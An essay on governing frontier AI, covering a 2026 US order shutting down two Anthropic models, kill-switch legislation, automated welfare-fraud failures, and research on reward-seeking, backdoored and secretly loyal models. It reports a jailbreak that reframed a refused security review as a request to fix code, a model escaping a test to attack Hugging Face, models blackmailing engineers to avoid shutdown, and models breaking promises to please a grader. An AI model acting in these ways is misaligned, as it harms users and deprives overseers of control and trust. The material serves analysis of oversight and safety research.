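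International courts have less power over a strong state than a national court usually has over an official. Bustani's tribunal could award him money but could not make 48 governments take him back. There is also no world legislature that can cut off funds or let a mandate expire. The UN General Assembly represents governments, many of which did not win a free election. A global system would therefore need its own rule that its powers end unless members renew them. That rule would need careful drafting because, as the Section 702 certification shows, one overlapping approval can keep the powers in force.

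Support from other states saved ElBaradei, and an inspector could draw on similar support if many governments shared control. A two-member council would protect an inspector much less, because one hostile member would be half the council.

Leaks would be the hardest check to reproduce in a global system. Much of what the public knows about these abuses came directly or indirectly from people who broke secrecy rules and from newspapers that published what they revealed. Gun faced prosecution in Britain until the government dropped the case in 2004. Snowden, who faces espionage charges in the United States, has lived in Russia since 2013, beyond the reach of the agency he exposed. A person who leaked a global system's secrets would need refuge in a country that the system's custodians could not pressure.

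## Government power to shut down AI models in 2026

A shutdown is much harder to hide than the FBI's improper searches, which stayed secret for more than a year. When the US government acted against two of Anthropic's AI models on Friday 12 June 2026, the company cut off every customer within hours. The episode is the clearest test so far of how a government uses the power to stop frontier AI.

### The order of 12 June

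Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Under the directive, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

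Two days earlier, in an essay of 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block models. He wanted qualified outsiders to test frontier models for cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other risks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his view that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment showed to be unacceptably dangerous. Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the letter, Anthropic said it still supported such a power if a law made the process transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, but that this order did not meet those conditions. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed letting the government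 block risky training as well.

### A legal route designed for other goods

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The bureau had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

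The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

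It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. When someone in Paris types a question, the model never leaves the company's servers. The bureau said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

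The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The rules do not treat sharing the version of a program that computers run with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct its source code from that version. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help people build cyberweapons. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

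Commerce had published no standard that the models had failed to meet. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence and asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would restore access, and who in the administration would decide.

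The following month Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order because the rules did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications, so a single export can need review by more departments than an order that cuts off a model worldwide.

### Two accounts of the danger

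The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable. He said the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details, as Elly Rostoum writes for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

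Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who thought the order harmed US security. The researchers had taken code with known vulnerabilities and added deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

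Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. The government has not published its own evaluation.

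Officials did not have those results on 12 June. They knew that only safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release, and that someone had already bypassed one. If they feared a broader bypass, they had reason to shut the model down before investigating. But the same reasoning could justify shutting down any frontier model, because every safeguard now in use has weaknesses. Anthropic argued that applying the standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

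### The suspicion of favouritism

The government was already in a court fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, so it looked as though a competitor might have been able to get a rival's product withdrawn.

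Kessler denied this. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers later tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

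Some evidence supports Kessler. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also limited the release of its newest model at the government's request that month, so Anthropic was not the only company officials were worried about. But the government made that request before OpenAI's release, whereas its order to Anthropic came after the company had released its model. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters, in a story carried by teiss, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Without the government's evidence, outsiders could not tell whether officials were alarmed or retaliating against Anthropic.

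### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including organizations that defend critical infrastructure, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5. The Pentagon, Anthropic's opponent in court, therefore had a say in whether the company's main product could return. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

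In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" could mean much more than protection against hackers, and Commerce did not say how it had measured it.

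Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass was serious enough to act on. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a bypass on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, though companies would be helping to write the standard for judging their own products.

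The order also gave other companies a reason to cooperate with the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if its developer did not cooperate.

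### The AI Kill Switch Act as a design for a key

Ted Lieu, one of the four members of Congress who had questioned Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran on 23 July. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would instead give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security and set out a procedure for using it.

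It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to train. They would have to stay able to slow, suspend or shut down the system. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

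- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only unintended behaviour of the second kind has to cause harm. AI systems often pursue unintended goals in minor ways, so a Secretary looking for a pretext might find one. The response would have to be proportionate, and a court could enforce that requirement. The Secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could use those updates to extend the power to more of them.

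The main differences from the June order are in the procedure:

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Ground for acting | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A covered incident |
| Who must be told | The company, privately | The company, its users where practicable, and Congress |
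| Reconsideration | No published procedure | Company has 48 hours to ask the same Secretary, and the order stays in force |
| If the Secretary does not reply | No published rule | Counts as a refusal after five days |
| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company asks within 60 days |
| Test for lifting the order | None published | None stated |

The Secretary consults two officials, but neither could block an order, so approval is not divided. The president can also dismiss all three. If the June order had come under this procedure, Anthropic would have received a refusal within a week, but the models could have stayed off for the remaining 11 days while it waited for the court. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company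 that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days.

Lieu's office says the bill deals with the problems behind two recent incidents, but neither is clearly covered. In the first, the bypass of Fable 5, a person tricked the model into helping. This might count as loss of control if the model acted against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. In the second, in July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill exempts structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, while OpenAI had not released this one. Lawyers could reply that the exemption for adversarial tests requires a controlled environment,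 which the model had left, but that would not address the fact that the model was unreleased.

The bill would also leave the export rules in place, so an official who could not identify a covered incident could still send a letter like Lutnick's.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill, but as of September there was no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

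### Critics and supporters of a legal kill switch

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought Commerce had a plausible legal basis but called its letter "standardless". He wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for any such power. The Act provides more of the process than of the standards. In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) still found that lawmakers' proposals left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

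Security writers object to the switch itself. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the act to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year. Like NVIDIA, the article warns that attackers would target a shutdown mechanism, at a time when banks and power grids are coming to depend on AI. It adds that foreign governments may avoid American systems that Washington can turn off.

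Supporters answer that control makes people more willing to use a technology. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. The June episode also weakens the comparison with the Clipper Chip. Anthropic turned off its models without any law requiring a switch, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can generally do so. The bill would have the company carry out the shutdown and would not require a remote control for officials. The security objection would be stronger if the department's rules later required one.

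A legal order is also useless if nobody can carry it out. In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its controllers, but they regard this scenario as science fiction and a poor basis for policy. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues take the possibility seriously and conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the electricity fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide on a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

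Even the chief executive of Hugging Face, which the OpenAI model had attacked, was ambivalent about the bill. He wanted companies to be required to publicly disclose attacks by AI agents, but stopped short of supporting a government power to slow those agents down, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

### Britain's refusal

British legislators proposed adding a similar power to a cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drew up an amendment with the campaign group ControlAI. It would let a government minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency", according to the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed comparable powers and called them a "vital safety net", ITPro reported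 in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

The government rejected a call for a "kill switch" in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue*, 2026). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a good objection when the attacker uses servers abroad, but it does not apply to a dangerous system running in a British data centre, which Sobel's amendment could reach.

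In October the government proposed its own clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government sought this power after turning down one that would have let it act within the UK. To use the new power abroad, ministers would need the cooperation of foreign companies or their governments.

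### When a company or a foreign state holds the switch

Governments also fear that someone else could switch off systems they rely on. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer told a court that if Anthropic disliked a military operation, it might go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software". The military still kept using Claude and relied on it heavily to select targets in Iran.

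The courts have disagreed about the case. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the government's supporting record as "slim". But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

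A presidential memorandum of June 2026 responded to the same worry by directing national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that only a week later, Commerce made Anthropic disable Mythos for allied governments, some of which were using it to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

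China had raised a similar concern about hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. American lawmakers had recently proposed location checks for exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. Even unproven, such suspicion is a problem for any enforcement system built into chips. China would want proof that the US government had no secret access of its own, because American companies design most of the leading chips.

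### From one government to a global custodian

The June order shows that a global custodian can exist without a treaty. One national official signed a letter, and people in every country lost access to two models. Most of them could challenge the decision only in American courts. The order applied worldwide because the models ran on servers that an American company controlled. The US government could not have recalled Kimi K2.7, because its Chinese developer had published it for anyone to download and run.

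A global system would try to close that gap, but the gap also limited the damage from a possible mistake. For 18 days, customers could switch to OpenAI's models, Chinese models or Anthropic's older ones. A custodian able to stop every frontier model could leave them with no substitute.

The government faced several pressures to restore access. Anthropic could publish its side, Bloomberg obtained and printed the letter, members of both parties demanded explanations, and a customer sued. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could also have shaken confidence in American AI, which gave the administration a commercial reason to settle. A global custodian set up to prevent catastrophe might not share that commercial interest.

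The June order shows that officials will sometimes act quickly on disputed evidence, which is a different danger from the paralysis that vetoes can cause. Commerce could reverse its decision with another letter, but under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state might respond to equally disputed evidence by bombing a data centre, which would be much harder to undo. One case cannot show how often a custodian would make mistakes or abuse its power, and nobody knows whether the June order prevented an attack.

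## Whom a machine guardian would obey and how it could fail

The officials who cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 acted on evidence that others disputed. Supporters of machine guardians hope a program would decide such cases more consistently. Governments have already used programs to accuse people of breaking rules, mostly in welfare systems, and two of those programs made the same mistake many thousands of times.

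### One mistake, repeated thousands of times

In October 2013 Michigan began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that looked for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. For almost two years it could find someone guilty without any official reviewing the case. The state could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

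Averaging quarterly wages across weeks was a main cause of the false accusations, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on what a person earned each week. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 early in a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The average is $500 a week, so the worker would seem to have hidden $500 in every week of unemployment. The system also had trouble importing data. It often accused people based on incomplete information, as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports.

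That 93 percent comes from the first 22,427 cases that the state rechecked, of which it overturned 20,965, according to the Associated Press (2017). The rate was slightly lower in the full review, which covered 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of them alone, and the state reversed 85 percent of those, Michigan Public (2017) reported. Some of the people the state cleared may still have received too much money, because a reversal meant only that they had not committed fraud.

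Staff had taken some part in the other cases, but the findings were still unreliable. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had rechecked that year. These may have been harder cases, but the figure is a reason to be wary of any system in which a program picks suspects and a person confirms its choice.

Correcting the damage took much longer than causing it. The state stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015. It kept collecting the money until January 2017, when a court-approved agreement made it wait for staff to review each case (Associated Press, 2017). In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court gave final approval to a further $20 million in compensation only in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). MiDAS had affected about 40,000 people, but the state's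 supreme court had excluded anyone who first lost money before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 eligible for the compensation, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran in full from 2016 to 2019, spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming welfare. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, but the automated scheme could send that many letters in a week. People who could not find old payslips had trouble disproving the debt.

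Every debt that rested on averaging alone was unlawful, because the law required debts to be calculated from the person's actual income in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, and a tribunal began ruling against such debts in 2017, but the department neither appealed the rulings nor stopped raising the debts. It conceded the point in court in November 2019. A federal judge later found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025, nine years after the full launch, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

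Human officials also misread rules, but they rarely all do so in the same way. Suppose 100 officials each have a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding a rule. On average, five will decide cases wrongly, and colleagues may notice that their results look odd. If one program with the same 5 percent chance of error replaces them all, there is a 95 percent chance that it decides every case correctly and a 5 percent chance that it decides every case wrongly. The average error rate is the same, but a misunderstanding does far more harm, and there are no colleagues' results to compare with the program's.

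A global enforcement system could easily repeat the averaging mistake. A program might estimate how much AI training a data centre had done from its electricity use. Older chips use more power for each operation, so the program would flag every site in the world that still ran them, all on the same day. If the chips needed a keep-alive signal to run, the sites would stop before anyone had heard an appeal.

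A program's errors are easier to trace and correct than prejudice spread across a hundred officials. Michigan could list every case that MiDAS had decided and check them again, but there is no such list of the cases that prejudice affected. Engineers can also correct a faulty rule everywhere at once. But someone has to admit the fault first, and in both places the people who could do so had reasons to delay.

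### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. It was to take over decisions about public contracts, a notorious source of corruption, and Rama promised that tenders would become completely free of it. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services.

AKSHI, the agency that runs the Albanian government's computer systems and buys much of its technology, built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Anti-corruption prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders, the crime Diella was meant to end. House arrest is not a conviction, and the accusations concerned the agency's own contracts rather than any tampering with Diella.

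The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. People also had to choose the criteria for scoring bids, supply the documents, update the software and decide whether to accept its recommendations.

A machine may reduce the number of people worth bribing. A company that once had to bribe officials in a dozen ministries would need to bribe only whoever maintained the scoring software. That is an improvement if outsiders can watch those few people closely, but it makes corruption easier if they work in secret. Albania could let rival bidders see the criteria and rerun the scoring. This would be harder for a global inspectorate because states would object to publishing the evidence from their own data centres.

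### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

The people who controlled Diella were visible, but a guardian's training could also leave it with aims that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader seems likely to reward. Both kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

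Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Finally, each copy faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

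| Version of o3 | Grader described as rewarding completion | Grader described as rewarding honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version almost always kept its promises when honesty seemed advantageous. An inspector who saw only those results would have called it trustworthy.

The pattern also appeared in trivial preferences about programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, which Højmark and colleagues tested in 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers also examined versions of a different model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted in the grader's favour by 86 percentage points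 on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These were experimental versions, and the strength of the trend varied by task. Safety training might have reduced it. But Højmark and colleagues explain that the usual remedy for a bad habit, adding training cases that expose it, could fail. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on the new cases too, so there is nothing to penalize.

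This weakens the argument that people can test a program more thoroughly than a judge. Testers who changed only the country's name might find no bias, because the test itself rewards fairness. If a faction later took over the grading, it could gain control of the guardian, which might start to favour the faction's allies even though its published goal had not changed.

### Whether better aims carry over to new situations

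Developers can also try to train good aims directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this after some of its models, in tests, blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

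Another method, which needed far less data, used training examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This reduced misconduct to about zero, even though the test put the AI itself in the dilemma and let it act. Most of the improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

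So some good behaviour carried over to situations unlike the training. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it hides a problem without fixing it.

Seven months later, a colleague at the same company was less hopeful overall. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

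The two judgments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed on older models that carefully chosen training can generalize well, while Lindsey was describing how often training does so in practice. A guardian's training would have to generalize well to the cases that are hardest to rehearse. Its most important decision might be how to respond to a coup in one of its founding states, and developers could not know from staged coups how it would act in a real one.

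### Secret loyalties

Someone could also deliberately give a guardian the wrong aims. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe AI systems with secret loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. Such a system appears to serve its official purpose but is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group. The head of an AI company might order the secret loyalty, or a few employees or a foreign intelligence service might insert it without the head's knowledge.

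The loyalty could then spread without further human help, because AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. A disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to later models, including ones the company sold to an army. The models might behave perfectly for years, then all change sides at a moment the plotters chose.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence against hidden behaviour. If the behaviour appears in one case out of a million, testers who try 10,000 random cases have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The chance could be much smaller if a secret password triggers the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

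Publishing the guardian's design would not solve this either, because a trained model is billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they can read the rules of a simple program. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits for secret loyalties and strong security around the training process. A global guardian would need both, and several rival states would need to be able to inspect its training from the start, because a loyalty inserted early could be hidden from inspectors who arrived later.

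An openly obedient machine may be as dangerous as a disloyal one. If the guardian does whatever its lawful operator orders, a president or council can use it to carry out a coup without needing hidden code in it.

### The many hands that a tyrant needs

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only as much power as his subjects give him. Hume made the narrower claim that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

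Guards sometimes refuse orders. The plotters of the August 1991 coup at one point held all the Soviet nuclear briefcases, but they also needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Even a regime whose agents mostly obey needs many of them. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one person in 59. Any of them could warn a friend, lose a file or talk to a journalist. Some people with access to surveillance have used it to spy on their partners, but others have exposed what their agencies were doing. Davidson and colleagues argue that machines able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check, because a small group could then seize and keep power without persuading anyone.

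Needing many people to carry out orders makes tyranny slower and less certain, but it has often failed to prevent it. Hitler and Stalin had plenty of willing staff. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion offered to excuse any man who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a milder case, some compliance officers warned their superiors that the debts were false, but the letters still went out.

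### A machine that refuses

Machines might also take over the task of refusing. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic tries to give its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) note that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many human hands". They want Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the bid uses a fair process such as an election, whether courts or a free press can still check the result, and whether the organizers act openly.

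Copies of one model would tend to refuse an order together or obey it together, which changes the odds of stopping a coup. Suppose a coup needs 100 army units and fails if at least 20 of them refuse. If each unit has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, the coup fails about 99 percent of the time. If copies of one model control all 100 units and the model has a 30 percent chance of refusing, the coup fails only 30 percent of the time. Real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their decisions are not independent, but they are less alike than copies of a program. A model that refused 99.9 percent of the time would still be a better safeguard than most armies. Whether a model is that reliable depends on how well its training worked and on nobody having inserted an exception.

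A guardian that can refuse orders is also harder to correct. If it has a flaw like the one in MiDAS, people must be able to shut it down and retrain it, but a usurper would give the same commands. A tyrant can therefore use a machine that obeys every order to change. But a machine that resists orders it judges illegitimate may also resist honest people trying to repair it, since the flaw could be in its judgment of legitimacy.

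Askell and colleagues choose a compromise. Claude may act as a conscientious objector and decline to take part in something it judges wrong, but it must not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. If Anthropic were guilty of extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but still not fight back. For now, not undermining human oversight generally takes priority over Claude's other ethical judgments, because current training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing.

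The compromise protects against the machine's errors but gives up some protection against its owners. A usurper who controlled the training process could respond to a refusal by retraining the model until it stopped refusing, which could be done much faster than changing the minds of a regiment. The refusal would still delay the usurper, and engineers would have to do the retraining unless machines did that too. Dividing the authority to retrain among several custodians would make the usurper's task harder, but it would also bring back the problems of threshold schemes, including the risk that a few members block an urgent repair.

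Even a machine guardian's passive refusal can have large effects. If the systems it controls need a regular keep-alive signal from it, refusing to act shuts them all down, whereas if they run until it triggers an off switch, refusing lets a forbidden project continue. Designers would have to decide in advance which outcome a conscientious objection should cause, and anyone who wanted that outcome would then have a reason to provoke an objection.

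### Why the checks could fail together

Even if developers solved all these problems and built a guardian that honestly tried to do its job, people might still be unable to govern it, argues Rost (2026) in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost considers an AI that is well designed on paper but far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited mandate, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Human institutions could override or dissolve it, and its powers would lapse unless they regularly renewed them.

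The usual checks all depend on overseers who can understand what they oversee. When they can, one check may make up for the weakness of another. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor, see for themselves whether prices are rising, and appoint someone else. But if nobody could follow a machine guardian's reasoning, its published records would mean little, and overseers could not assess its answers to their questions or know when to penalize it.

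If three independent checks each miss one serious abuse in five, all three miss the same abuse in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2³). But if all three depend on the same understanding, and the overseers lack it in one case in five, all three fail in 20 percent of cases.

Rost extends this from accountability to legitimacy and freedom from domination. On one widely held view, legitimate power requires reasons that citizens can follow and could accept. Freedom from domination requires that citizens can effectively contest what their rulers do, however kind those rulers are. Like accountability, both standards assume that the governed can at least roughly understand those who govern them. Political theorists have rarely stated this assumption because every government so far has consisted of people.

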